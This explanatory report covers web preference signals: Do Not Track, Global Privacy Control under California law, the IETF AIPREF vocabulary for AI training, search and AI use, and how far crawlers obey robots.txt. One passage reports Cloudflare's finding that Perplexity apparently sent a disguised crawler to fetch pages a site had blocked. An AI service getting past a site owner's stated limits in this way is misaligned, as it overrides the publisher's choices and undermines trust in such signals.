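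In July 2013 the group considered a proposal from the DAA. According to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), the proposal would have required companies to limit how long they kept the exact addresses of pages a user had visited, but let them continue collecting presumed interests such as "interested in travel". The group rejected the proposal, and the DAA left in September. The remaining members redesigned the signal to work with several sets of compliance rules instead of one. The group closed in 2019 without producing a Recommendation.

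When Microsoft announced its decision, the group had been at work for eight months, had two months left on its charter, and had not agreed on a definition of tracking. These facts, which Tene and Hughes report themselves, are evidence against their suggestion that the group would have been in fairly good shape without Microsoft's decision and the other outside shocks. Microsoft's default took away the advertisers' reason to keep talking, but even if the signal had been off by default, the group would still have had to agree on what it meant.

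### Whether the delay served the advertisers

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who took part, gave a harsher explanation in *Do Not Track, the privacy tool used by millions of people*. He said the threat of federal legislation led advertisers to negotiate around 2011, but it gradually disappeared. In his view, the long negotiations helped the industry by creating "the illusion of a voluntary self-regulatory process" that made regulation seem unnecessary.

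The threat of legislation was real for a time. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that wanted a compromise, reported that Leibowitz had promised to support legislation if there was no meaningful standard by the end of the year. Congress passed no such law. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, told Tene and Hughes that the industry benefited from having no agreement, because companies could keep tracking people while the talks went on.

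It is harder to show that the advertisers planned this. They were not a single bloc, and some of their representatives said they worried more about rivals using the standard against them than about the privacy advocates. The DAA also made a concrete proposal. But Narayanan's argument does not depend on a plan, because advertisers lost nothing by waiting.

The FTC's powers strengthened the incentive to ignore Do Not Track, because adopting it carried a legal risk that ignoring it did not. Without a privacy statute, the FTC could act against a company that broke a public promise to follow a code, but not against one that never made the promise. California required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by disclosing that it did not respond. Chrome still had the Do Not Track setting in July 2026 (Zimmeck 2026, *Background and Development of Global Privacy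 Control*).

### Global Privacy Control

Sebastian Zimmeck, a computer scientist and former lawyer at Wesleyan University, is a co-founder of Global Privacy Control (GPC), which began in 2020. By then California had passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018, which gave residents a right to opt out of the sale of their personal information. Using that right meant finding the opt-out page on every site. Zimmeck compares GPC to a little robot that presses the button on each one. It sends this line:

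```
Sec-GPC: 1
```

*Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (Zimmeck, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) defines the signal as a request not to sell a person's data, share it with anyone other than the party the person means to deal with, or use it to target advertising across sites, "except as permitted by law". The only valid value is 1, and a server must treat any other value, including 0, as if the signal were absent.

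The terms follow the CCPA and similar state laws. In California, a sale includes handing over data for something of value other than money, and sharing means disclosing it for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses. If a shop sends a list of its visitors to an advertising network in return for free analytics, it may have sold their data even though it received no money. The drafters did not have to negotiate whether such an exchange counts as a sale, because the legislature had already decided that.

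Zimmeck and colleagues also learned from Do Not Track's engineering and left out any way to extend the header's value, so a new term would need a new header. Programmers had tended to check earlier headers for an exact match instead of parsing the value, and any later addition would have broken those checks.

A site can also publish a small file declaring that it supports GPC. More than 385,000 sites had done so by 14 August 2026, according to W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), the public record of the W3C's technical review. Like the compact policies of P3P, the file is easy to copy and does not prove that the site complies. The same record cites Amazon's report of about 349.5 million requests in 2025 to opt out of cross-site advertising. The large majority came from visits with GPC already on, though one person can account for many visits.

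### What California requires, and by when

According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026), a business that receives the signal must stop selling and sharing any data linked to that browser or device, including profiles filed under a code such as "user1234". If the visitor is logged in, the duty covers all data linked to the account.

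The business must do this as soon as feasibly possible and within 15 business days at most. If it sells the visitor's data between receiving the signal and acting on it, it must tell the buyers and pass the request on to them. Pages can contact advertising networks as they load, so data may be sold long before the deadline. Zimmeck and colleagues suggest that a site handle each web request as though the visitor had already opted out, which also avoids running a full opt-out procedure for every image on the page.

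If the visitor previously agreed to the sale of their data in the shop's own settings, the signal overrides that choice. The shop may point out the conflict and ask for consent again, but not through a misleading design. It must also display whether it has processed the signal, for example with the words "Opt-Out Preference Signal Honored".

California has enforced these rules through settlements in which failure to honour GPC was an issue:

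| Company | Year | Amount | Who brought the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora, cosmetics | 2022 | $1.2 million | Attorney General |
| Healthline, health publishing | 2025 | $1.55 million | Attorney General |
| Tractor Supply, rural retail | 2025 | $1.35 million | Privacy agency |
| Disney, entertainment | 2026 | $2.75 million | Attorney General |
| PlayOn Sports, youth sports media | 2026 | $1.1 million | Privacy agency |

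The settlement amounts cover whole cases, so they do not show the penalty for ignoring the signal alone. Zucker-Scharff, Brookman and Zimmeck note in *Global Privacy Control (GPC) Legal and Implementation Considerations Guide* that the case against Sephora also depended on the company's narrow reading of "sale". Borrowing a legal definition did not end arguments about what the word means, but it let a regulator or a court settle them. The sums are small for a company of Disney's size. The orders that come with them may matter more, since Sephora had to agree to treat GPC as an opt-out from then on.

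### Why the counts of states differ

The California agency counts at least a dozen states that require businesses to honour such signals. Four are in the West (California, Oregon, Montana and Colorado), three in the middle of the country (Texas, Nebraska and Minnesota) and five in the East (Connecticut, New Jersey, New Hampshire, Maryland and Delaware). Louisiana follows in January 2027 and Vermont in January 2028. The W3C's review record lists "at least five", namely California, Connecticut, Colorado, Oregon and New Jersey.

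The larger figure counts laws that require businesses to respect some universal opt-out signal, even if no one has named a specific one. Fewer states have officially recognised GPC by name. Colorado keeps a register of binding signals, which listed only GPC when the state published it in February 2024. Connecticut and New Jersey named GPC in published guidance. Texas and Nebraska accept a signal that another state's law already recognises, so GPC can count there even if no official has mentioned it. Someone drafting a legal notice needs the longer list, but only the shorter one shows which regulators have endorsed GPC.

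### The two signals side by side

Do Not Track and GPC are almost the same piece of engineering, but they differ on most of the seven questions that any preference signal has to answer:

| Question | Do Not Track | GPC |
|---|---|---|
| What do the words mean? | The group never settled what "tracking" covers | Do not sell or share my data or use it for cross-site advertising |
| Who may speak? | The user, though Microsoft chose for its users | The user, or a privacy tool the user has picked |
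| What does silence mean? | No stated preference | No stated preference |
| Which statement wins? | A site could ask the user for an exception | In California, the signal overrides earlier settings on a site |
| What must the receiver do? | Nothing, unless it had promised to | In California, stop within 15 business days |
| What exceptions hold? | Still in dispute when the advertisers left | Whatever the local law permits, and a site's use of its own data |
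| Who may change the words? | The W3C group | The W3C for the header, legislatures for its legal effect |

The duty to respond comes from law. A website that receives "Sec-GPC: 1" from a Californian may owe that person a response, but the same line from someone in a state without a privacy statute creates no specific duty. A vague header can also have legal effect where a general privacy law exists. In 2023 a Berlin court ruled against LinkedIn for refusing to respond to Do Not Track, an older signal. Even with a law in place, companies in California did not honour GPC until regulators pursued them.

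The signal's wording qualified it for that legal treatment. California recognises a signal only if its users can tell that it opts them out of sale and sharing, which a browser setting labelled "Do Not Track" does not make clear. The narrower scope also removed some opponents' reasons to fight, since a publisher may still use what readers do on its own site to target advertisements there. A narrow scope alone would not have been enough, as the W3C group rejected the DAA's 2013 proposal, which was also narrow. Advocates in that group were being asked to make concessions voluntarily, whereas California's legislature had already fixed the compromise.

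Timing is harder to separate from law. Do Not Track's drafters had to negotiate under a threat of legislation that faded. GPC's drafters started two years after the CCPA passed, and in January 2021, years before the signal became a W3C working draft, California's Attorney General issued guidance that it was binding. Opponents could not block that guidance by prolonging a working group's discussions. A narrow signal launched in 2011 would have had no state privacy law to borrow its terms from, so GPC's timing was better largely because the law already existed.

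### What GPC leaves out

Where no law applies, Zimmeck and colleagues let websites interpret the signal as they find most appropriate. The user sees the same switch either way and may overestimate its effect.

Even where the law is strong, GPC is also limited in scope, because it does not cover deleting data or profiling people on a company's own site. A large shop that records every product a customer looks at can keep using that record to sell her things. Companies with the most data of their own therefore lose the least, while a small publisher that depends on outside advertising networks has to change more.

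Whether tools should send the signal by default is still unsettled. The specification allows a tool to send it without asking, possibly because that matches what most of the tool's users expect. Brave, a browser sold on its privacy features, turns it on for everyone. Colorado's regulations bar pre-installed general-purpose browsers from sending the signal by default, but allow products marketed as protecting privacy to do so, because choosing such a product counts as choosing to opt out. Internet Explorer's default in 2012 would have broken this rule. The rule is workable, but someone who picks Brave only because it is fast opts out without meaning to.

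From 1 January 2027, California's Opt Me Out Act will require every browser to give people a way to send an opt-out signal. It does not require browsers to turn the signal on by default, so its effect will depend largely on how easy the setting is to find. *Intent to Prototype* (Czarnecki, January 2026) proposed building GPC into Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome.

### The W3C review and the European proposal

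GPC is still a Working Draft, the first of the W3C's three stages. PPC Land's *Explaining GPC* describes the version of 11 June 2026. In October the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new designs, recorded its verdict as "satisfied, but with concerns". One reviewer asked how the signal differed from Do Not Track, and another answered that GPC is attached directly to a law. The main concern was that the design follows particular American statutes and offers no way to extend the header, which might limit its use elsewhere. Its defenders replied that Europe could have a similar header. A smaller problem involved service workers, which are scripts that run in the background and may serve several pages at once. In November the editors planned to remove GPC from them.

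In Europe, by contrast, websites generally need consent before they set advertising cookies, so a user who does nothing has not agreed to them. Consent banners ask for that agreement. GPC can signal only refusal, so it could spare people from rejecting banners one by one but could not give consent for them. It might also count as an objection under Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people object when a company relies on its own "legitimate interest" instead of consent. Zucker-Scharff and colleagues report that no European regulator has explicitly taken that position.

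On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88b on privacy preference signals to the GDPR, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The article was still only a proposal in August 2026. GPC's supporters told the W3C that the Commission had expressed interest in adopting their signal. A study by Zimmeck and five co-authors, reported in PPC Land's *GPC could cut EU consent banners but law must catch up first*, assesses whether GPC could serve as the signal under Article 88b.

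## Defining the contested words: AI training and search

The drafters of Global Privacy Control took the meaning of "sale" from state law. The IETF's AI Preferences working group, AIPREF, has no statute to take its definitions from. Keller and Thomson, who edit its vocabulary, intend it for use both in countries where a stated preference creates legal duties and in countries where it does not. The group therefore has to define "AI training" and "search" itself, a task the Do Not Track group never finished for "tracking".

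### From the charter to a failed last call

The IETF launched AIPREF nearly two years ago, partly because of work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, according to Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington (*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, 2026). The charter, published on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, calls for a vocabulary, a way to attach preferences to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. It covers AI "development, deployment, and use", and "use" caused most of the difficulty.

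The first vocabulary came from Open Future, the organisation Keller works for. As Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) explains, the July 2025 version had five categories, some inside others:

```
Automated processing
    AI training
        Generative AI training
    AI use
    Search
```

A site owner who refused an outer category also refused everything inside it, unless they answered separately for an inner one. "Search" was included so that a newspaper could refuse AI and still appear in search results.

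That July, the group planned to submit its drafts in August and wanted something "good enough to be shipped quickly", according to the IETF minutes. A design meeting in London had left the impression that consensus was close, although the discussion of "AI use" had been rushed. This category covered feeding content to any trained model as part of the model's operation. Critics on the mailing list objected that, as more software includes some AI, it would come to cover almost anything a person does with a web page. On 8 August the chairs told the editors to remove the category because they saw no path to consensus in the foreseeable future.

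The schedule still slipped after the category was removed. The chairs issued a last call on draft 03, which Keller and Thomson had published on 5 September. Needham (2025), of the BBC, replied in *WG Last Call* on the final day, 18 September. Five days later, the area director moved both of the group's deadlines from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the IETF's group history. In their IETF slides for a meeting in Zürich that began on 30 September, the chairs stated that the last call had failed.

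The chairs said the group had seemed to agree at a meeting in Brussels in April, but many people had joined since then. It was only now apparent how strongly participants disagreed. The chairs thought consensus on training was possible, but saw little on AI use or on the outermost category. They listed the text about when someone may ignore a preference as an open question.

They also asked whether the group should publish the training preference on its own. They argued that site owners had no standard, widely recognised way to express any preference about AI, so even a minimal standard would be significant progress. Open Future had already argued against this in August, saying that a vocabulary that left out AI use would largely match what AI developers wanted. It also argued that publishers would respond by refusing all automated processing except search, a much blunter statement than the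 group hoped to encourage.

More than a year later, the group has not published even a minimal standard, and others have introduced alternatives. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes how Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, launched its own terms "ai-train", "ai-input" and "search" in September 2025. The RSL Collective, a licensing initiative supported mainly by US publishers, later released another protocol.

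### Judging what comes out instead of what goes in

Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes how participants at the Zürich meeting tried defining the terms with output-based categories instead of input-based ones. Input-based categories concern what a company feeds into a model, and output-based categories concern what its product shows people.

Search engines were the main reason to try an output-based category. According to IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), one participant said in March 2026 that no search engine currently works without AI, and that "classic" and "AI" search differ only in their output. A newspaper that refused all AI processing would therefore also drop out of ordinary search listings. Under an output-based category, the search company could process the newspaper's pages internally as it liked, as long as it did not use them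 to generate what readers saw.

The editors drafted a category called "AI output", and participants examined it in November 2025. It appealed to publishers because they already ask whether their work ended up in the product. But one participant imagined a content owner who allows model training but refuses AI output. If a company trains a code-writing model on that content, does every program the model writes count as output? Others pointed out that one product may combine components from several companies, and a company that supplies one component cannot promise what happens three steps later. Much of the wording was still in doubt at the end of the IETF minutes.

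Draft 05, which Keller and Thomson published in December 2025, had only two categories, one for foundation models and one for search. By March, the group had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary (IETF, 2026). Part of the Zürich idea survives in the current definitions, which aim to describe "concrete, observable outcomes" and avoid a system's internal details.

Since draft 07, the categories no longer nest, which makes them easier to explain. The outermost category has not been restored, so a site owner has no way to refuse uses that nobody has thought of yet. Supporters of a broad category can point out that AI training was such a use when most of the web's content was written. Critics can answer that a blanket refusal would also block future uses that the owner might welcome.

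### What counts as AI training

Draft 05 covered training or fine-tuning a foundation model, which it described as a large model that people can use for a wide range of tasks. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. The word "large" was a weakness. Some American definitions set the size as a number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts as it learns. At the March 2026 meeting, one participant called using a number dangerous because researchers are making smaller models that keep the abilities of bigger ones. Another observed that the writers and publishers who would use the signal are not experts on how companies build models. In April the group agreed to delete "large", according to IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026).

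The April meeting then chose between two definitions. One covered only models designed to generate content or capable of doing so, and the other covered AI models in general. In a poll, participants strongly preferred the broader one, and the group settled on wording about "the production or refinement of an AI model". Draft 06 appeared on 28 April.

By August the editors had narrowed it again. In draft 07, Keller and Thomson limited training to models "used to generate synthetic content". In draft 08, published in September after another meeting, they kept that limit and excluded models used for classification, ranking or scoring. Applying each wording to the same five cases shows how far the meaning has moved:

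| What a developer does with a page | Draft 05, December 2025 | Wording of April 2026 | Draft 07, August 2026 | Draft 08, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a spam filter from scratch | Not training | Training | Not training | Not training |
| Trains a small model that writes only limericks | Probably not training | Training | Training | Training |
| Fine-tunes a general model to answer doctors' questions | Training | Training | Training | Training |
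| Fine-tunes a general model to score essays and print a reason for each score | Training | Training | Unclear | Not training |
| Trains a general model for others to download and never runs it | Training | Training | Unclear until someone uses it | Training |

Draft 07 leaves the fourth row unclear because the printed reason is itself generated text. Draft 08 resolves this by excluding such models even if they explain their scores. It also resolves the fifth row by adding models that a developer makes available for generating content.

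The choice between purpose and use matters because a model can be put to a new use after training. If the definition depended on the developer's purpose, a company could train a model on a newspaper's archive to score essays and later sell it as a writing assistant, and under the definition it would never have trained a generative model. The broad April definition prevents this, but it also covers spam filters, which few newspapers object to.

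Under drafts 07 and 08, whether an "n" applies depends on how the model is used after training. The newspaper's "n" did not apply when the company trained its essay scorer, but it does once the company sells the model as a writing assistant, and by then the company cannot easily remove the archive from the model. Draft 08 exempts a model only if it performs exclusively non-generative tasks, so a cautious developer would respect every "n" from the start for any model it might want to reuse. The wording does not cover what a less cautious developer should do afterwards.

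Draft 07 may have reopened another loophole by bringing back the phrase "learned parameters". In April the group had agreed to avoid the words "weights" and "parameters", partly because developers might find a way around them. Some methods of adapting a model leave its original parameters unchanged and train a small additional set, and a developer could argue that this modifies nothing. The additional set probably counts as part of the new model's learned parameters, but a note explaining this, which participants discussed in April, would remove the doubt.

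Draft 08 also includes a section, which the editors have marked as undecided, on passing models on to others. To comply with the preferences attached to the training material, a developer would have to tell the model's recipient what they are, or at least which uses are consistent with them. Geopriv similarly sent rules about location data along with the data. The section fits awkwardly in a document that otherwise leaves compliance to the receiver, but without something like it, the buyer of the essay scorer would have no way to know that a newspaper had refused generative use.

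Cooper reports that in late October Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a separate training opt-out that uses the vocabulary's definition.

### What counts as search

Publishers wanted a word that would keep them in search results whatever else they refused. Suppose a travel blogger has written a guide to Lisbon, and a search engine might show it in four ways:

1. The title, a link and two sentences copied from the guide.
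2. The same two sentences translated into Japanese, with the link.
3. A link and the guide's whole packing list, copied word for word.
4. A new paragraph that combines the guide with five other pages, with links to all six.

Draft 05 required a link and allowed only verbatim excerpts from the page. The first and third displays therefore counted as search, although a reader who has the whole packing list may have no reason to visit the blog. The second display did not count as search because a translation is not verbatim.

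In April 2026 the group polled on whether to keep "verbatim", and 75 percent favoured removing it, mainly to allow translation and text-to-speech. Participants also preferred to judge an excerpt by whether it helps a user decide if the result is relevant. Draft 07 includes both changes, which reverse the second and third results. The Japanese excerpt now counts as search. The packing list counts only if it helps the reader choose between results, and that is harder to argue when the list completely answers the reader's question.

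The fourth display, a summary generated from the content, has never counted, and drafts 07 and 08 both exclude it even when it has links. The blogger who spoke for small sites at the November 2025 meeting was not satisfied with a link alone. He asked whether enough readers still reach the website to make the exchange fair, and said that nobody clicks through 91 links.

Draft 08 also removed two phrases from draft 07, one allowing only "non-substantive" changes to an excerpt and one specifying that existing limits on excerpt length apply before any translation. This gives a search company somewhat more freedom in what it displays. A new sentence gives search priority over the other categories. If the blogger writes "train-ai=n, search=y", a search company may still train a generative model on the guide, for example to write sample queries that improve its rankings, as long as it uses the model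 and its output only for search.

Without that priority, the "n" might push the blogger out of the listings. But the priority depends on whether a model serves only search or also helps to write summaries, and the blogger cannot tell which from outside. In November, one participant worried that people would agree to search without knowing what training came with it.

Cooper reported in early November 2026 that the group had mostly agreed on a provisional definition of search, after a longer and more heated discussion than it had needed to define training.

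### Pages that an AI system reads to answer a question

When someone asks a chatbot about an event from yesterday, the system usually searches the web, reads several pages and bases its answer on them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation or grounding. It doesn't change the model, so refusing training doesn't prevent this use. The group removed this use in August 2025, and draft 08 has restored it under the old name, "ai-use".

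The new definition is narrower than the old one. It covers only generative models, and it leaves out content that the user provides directly. The difficult cases are in the second limit:

- A student pastes the text of an article into a chatbot and asks for a summary. She has provided the article, so "ai-use" does not apply.
- She asks what happened in yesterday's election, and the system finds and reads five articles. "Ai-use" applies to all five.
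- She pastes the article's web address and the system fetches the page. The editors have recorded this as an open issue.

If pasting a link counts as providing the article directly, anyone can get around a publisher's refusal that way. If it doesn't count, a blind reader who asks an AI tool to describe the pictures on a page may find that the page's owner has refused this use, although a friend could describe the same pictures to her.

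This category matters more to publishers than training does. Open Future reported that many rights holders think "the damage has already been done" in training, while they still have some leverage over AI systems that need fresh pages. In March 2026 Needham told the group that AI systems misattribute information, which can harm a publisher's reputation, and that the vocabulary had to cover use after training.

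AI developers have largely preferred a vocabulary without the category. Cooper says that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have been active in the group, while OpenAI has contributed little. The developers' strongest argument, which doesn't depend on their commercial interests, is that copyright has never let publishers decide what software readers use on a page they have lawfully opened. Open Future, which wants a category of this kind eventually, conceded that a broad version would extend publishers' control beyond what copyright gives them.

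Publishers and their supporters answer that this is only a preference, which a receiver may ignore. The critics expect legislators to require compliance with whatever the IETF publishes, and they cite the EU's code of practice, whose signatories promise to follow robots.txt. Open Future replied that this promise covers only the training of general-purpose models, so it would give "ai-use" no additional force. That is correct about the current code, but a future legislature could still make the term binding. A signal can also gain legal force from an existing law, as Global Privacy Control did in California.

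The editors have partly addressed the objection about readers' own software by limiting the category to generative models and to content the user did not supply. Cooper still described the discussions as contentious in November.

### Working out the answer for one photograph

Each category in the vocabulary can be allowed, disallowed or unknown. Software evaluates each category separately and applies the most restrictive statement about it. A category that nobody has mentioned stays unknown.

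Suppose a freelance photographer puts a preference in the data stored inside a picture file, and the magazine that publishes the picture has a different one in its robots.txt file:

```
Photo metadata:   train-ai=n
robots.txt:       train-ai=y, search=y
```

| Category | Photographer | Magazine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Refuses | Permits | Disallowed |
| Search | No answer | Permits | Allowed |
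| AI use | No answer | No answer | Unknown |

A company that follows these preferences will not train its image generator on the picture. A search engine may list the picture and, because search has priority, may also use it to train models that serve only the search engine. The draft gives no guidance for a chatbot that finds the picture while answering a question, because it sets no default for "unknown".

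A licence would probably override the "n", and the rule that the most restrictive statement wins applies only when the receiver has no other way to resolve the conflict.

Everything so far assumes that the company has read both statements. The photographer's "n" is inside the picture, in a format that other organisations maintain, and in its charter the IETF only asks the group to cooperate with those organisations. A company whose software reads robots.txt but ignores picture data will find only "train-ai=y" and conclude that training is allowed. Keller and Thomson acknowledge that a receiver that has not implemented a method of attaching preferences will "remain ignorant" of any preference attached that way.

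Blocking crawlers can also make a publisher's refusal of AI training ineffective. In April the group confirmed that fetching a page and using it are separate matters. Under the companion draft by Illyes and Thomson, the preferences in robots.txt apply only to pages that crawlers may fetch. If the magazine blocks every crawler from its archive and also writes "train-ai=n", its refusal of training does not cover the archive. An AI company that obtains the same articles from another source will find no preference from the magazine.

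### How a typing error turns a refusal into permission

Software that reads a preference recognises only the exact values "y" and "n". Keller and Thomson specify that anything else under a known label is not an error and simply leaves the preference unknown. An unknown answer has no weight when software combines statements, so the magazine's "y" then decides the matter for the photographer:

| What the photographer writes | How software reads it | Result, given the magazine's "train-ai=y" |
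|---|---|---|
| train-ai=n | A refusal | Disallowed |
| train-ai=no | A known label with an unrecognised value | Allowed |
| train-ai="n" | A piece of quoted text instead of the bare letter | Allowed |
| ai-train=n | A label that is not in the vocabulary | Allowed |
| Train-AI=n | A line that it cannot parse because of the capitals | Allowed |
| train-ai=n, train-ai=y | Two answers, of which only the last counts | Allowed |

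The fourth error is easy to make because "ai-train" is Cloudflare's term. The fifth is broader, because software that cannot parse a line discards every preference in it. If the magazine wrote "search=y, Train-AI=n", its search preference would be lost too. In the last row, the "y" wins because it follows the "n" in the same line, whereas the "n" would win if the two were in separate statements.

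AIPREF software, like P3P software, ignores words it does not recognise so that the group can add new ones later. In P3P, the site that sent a meaningless word gained from it, whereas in AIPREF a person who uses an unrecognised word by mistake loses, and the AI company that benefits has done nothing wrong.

The group could treat an unrecognised value under a known label as a refusal. "Train-ai=no" would then work as the photographer intended, but someone who wrote "train-ai=yes" would have refused by accident. An accidental refusal is easier to repair than an accidental permission, since an owner can grant permission the next day, whereas a developer can hardly remove a picture from a finished model. However, the rule would make it hard to add new values later, because existing software would read them as refusals. Publishing software that checks the line before it goes online would help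 without any change to the standard, but it would not help people who edit the file by hand.

### Whether to name the reasons for ignoring a preference

Section 3.2 of the draft covers what a receiver should do with a preference, and the group has argued there about libraries, researchers and disabled readers. The current version, by Keller and Thomson, leaves the receiver free to follow or ignore a preference. It does not cover laws or contracts that might strengthen a preference, or purposes that might justify ignoring one.

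Draft 05 was much more specific. It listed free expression, safety, education, scholarship, research, preservation, interoperability and accessibility among the priorities that could justify ignoring a preference. Its four examples were a person with a disability who needs automated captions, a heritage organisation that wants to make old web collections easier to search, a university that builds research tools for its scholars, and a website that accepts uploads and trains software to detect harmful material.

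Supporters of the list had in mind institutions that avoid legal risk. At the November 2025 meeting, Lila Bailey argued that the text must preserve the idea that there are good reasons not to follow a preference. She added that cautious organisations might still follow it, which would disadvantage people who need accessible versions. A small library without a lawyer is more likely to disregard a preference if the standard itself mentions libraries.

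One objection to the list is that engineers have no authority to grant exceptions. Another is that readers could take any list as complete, so a use missing from it, such as journalism, would look less legitimate than before. In April those present wanted the document to stay neutral, neither looking like a licence nor suggesting that it takes away exceptions the law provides. They accepted a shorter text as a starting point, and by August the named reasons had disappeared.

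Libraries have lost less than it may seem, because copyright exceptions still apply. An archive that the law allows to keep copies may go on doing so, and the old list could not have given that right to an archive that lacked it. The list would have helped where a use is probably lawful but untested in court, and a manager has to decide whether to take the risk.

The neutral text also has a drawback for the group. Opposition to "AI use" came partly from people who feared for accessibility and research, and the list was an attempt to reassure them. According to Open Future, strengthening that language in the summer of 2025 had no noticeable effect on the opposition. This suggests that the critics worried less about what the IETF would write than about what legislators would do with it, which a paragraph in a technical document cannot control.

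### The objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposes the work partly for this reason. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 17 June 2026) defends automated access to public pages as a central benefit of an open internet. Journalists, security researchers, archives and price comparison services rely on such access.

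EFF objected to both AIPREF and Web Bot Auth, a second IETF group that is working on ways for crawlers to prove their identity cryptographically. It called Web Bot Auth "much more dangerous" because a site that can identify every crawler can admit only those on an approved list and charge them for access. It was concerned that preferences against AI expressed through AIPREF could become legally binding in some countries. Together, it argued, the proposals would give website operators veto power over archiving, investigations and accessibility tools.

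This argument is much stronger against identifying crawlers than against AIPREF's vocabulary. A preference doesn't block anything, and the working group has separated it from the rules on fetching pages. An archive can still collect a page marked "train-ai=n", and collecting a page is not training. Counting how often a company changes its prices is not training a generative model either, so none of the three categories would cover this work unless a journalist doing it gave the pages to a chatbot.

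EFF's point about legal force is harder to dismiss. EFF published its article before the editors restored "ai-use" in draft 08. If a legislature made that category binding, a research group that used a generative model to read thousands of public pages would need the owners' permission or a legal exception. EFF acknowledged that crawlers strain websites and that publishers' economic worries are understandable, but it did not propose another way for publishers to tell AI companies no, which is the need the working group was set up to meet.

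### The group in November 2026

Five days after the IETF's San Francisco meeting of 14 to 20 November, the chairs sent the mailing list a ruling on antitrust concerns, which participants had been raising more and more often. Nottingham (2026), in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, told participants that they may briefly state that competition law prevents them from joining a discussion, but should take any further concerns to the IETF's lawyers. The chairs will treat sustained arguments about antitrust as disruptive and moderate them.

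The ruling is reasonable for a technical meeting, since nobody there can decide a legal claim. It also limits what participants can say about "search". Google and Microsoft have almost all of the web search market and also build AI models, so the line between a search result and an AI summary affects their competitors as well as publishers. A participant who believes that the priority given to search favours those two companies must now argue instead that the definition is unclear or that software cannot apply it.

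## Getting a stated preference obeyed

The AIPREF drafts leave every company free to ignore a refusal. A company that reads "train-ai=n" will follow it if it has promised to, if a law or a contract obliges it to, if the site can shut its crawler out, or if it would lose customers or suppliers by ignoring the refusal. Most sites that refuse AI companies today rely on promises, and write robots.txt rules that name each company's crawler. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, found that 41.3 percent of the sites it checked block CCBot, the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free archives of the web. It found that 38.5 percent block ByteDance's Bytespider.

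### How often crawlers obey robots.txt

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran controlled tests of robots.txt files of differing strictness on their university's websites. They studied 40 days of access logs, which recorded 130 bots that identify themselves by name. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers were among the groups that rarely fetched the file. The exact rates may not apply to other sites, such as newspapers, which attract different crawlers. But changing the file on the same sites is a better method than comparing sites that chose their own rules.

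TollBit, a company that charges AI firms for access to publishers' pages, reports that the share of AI bot requests that violated robots.txt rose from 3.3 percent at the end of 2024 to about 13 percent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits when publishers worry about these violations. The share can also rise without any change in the bots' behaviour, because every new "Disallow" line turns some previously allowed requests into violations.

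In August 2025 Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, published a test of the AI search service Perplexity. Cloudflare set up new websites, barred all crawlers from them, and asked Perplexity about their contents. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's named crawler, Perplexity sent another one disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. In the same test, ChatGPT fetched robots.txt and stopped. Perplexity disputed the finding and argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is not crawling.

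A more recent figure is only weak evidence that AI companies ignore robots.txt. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, November 2026) reports a count by the firm ScalePost of requests to more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly 1 billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt. That is about 1.5 million fetches of the file, or up to 1,000 a day for each property. The robots.txt standard lets a crawler reuse its copy for a day, so a company could obey every rule and produce the same percentage.

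All of these counts concern fetching, which a site owner can see in the server's logs. Nobody outside an AI company can see whether a page it fetched went into a model. A training refusal is therefore much harder to check than a ban on crawling, and a company that ignores a training refusal is less likely to get caught.

### One line for four companies

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour one shared robots.txt instruction against AI training. The same afternoon Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, told the AIPREF mailing list that his company had started building support for it. Kelley had written the design, and submitted it that day as Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a ten-page Internet-Draft. This is the draft's example:

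```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A group of rules in robots.txt normally starts with a crawler's name. Kelley starts it with a "policy token", which stands for a use of the content, in this case AI training. The second line refuses that use for the whole site, and the third makes an exception for the press kit. A picture at /press-kit/logo.png matches both lines. The longer match applies, as in any robots.txt file, so the owner's refusal doesn't cover the picture.

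Existing software can read the token because the robots.txt standard allows letters, hyphens and underscores in a crawler's name. A program that doesn't recognize the token skips the group, as it would skip rules for another company's crawler. Some programs match names loosely, but the token's two underscores make it unlikely that one will mistake it for its own name (Kessler, 2026, *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*).

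The "Content-Usage" line that Illyes and Thomson designed for the working group can do more than Kelley's design, but it works with less of the software that crawlers already run. For example, Sasson (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's robots.txt parser drops lines that it does not recognise.

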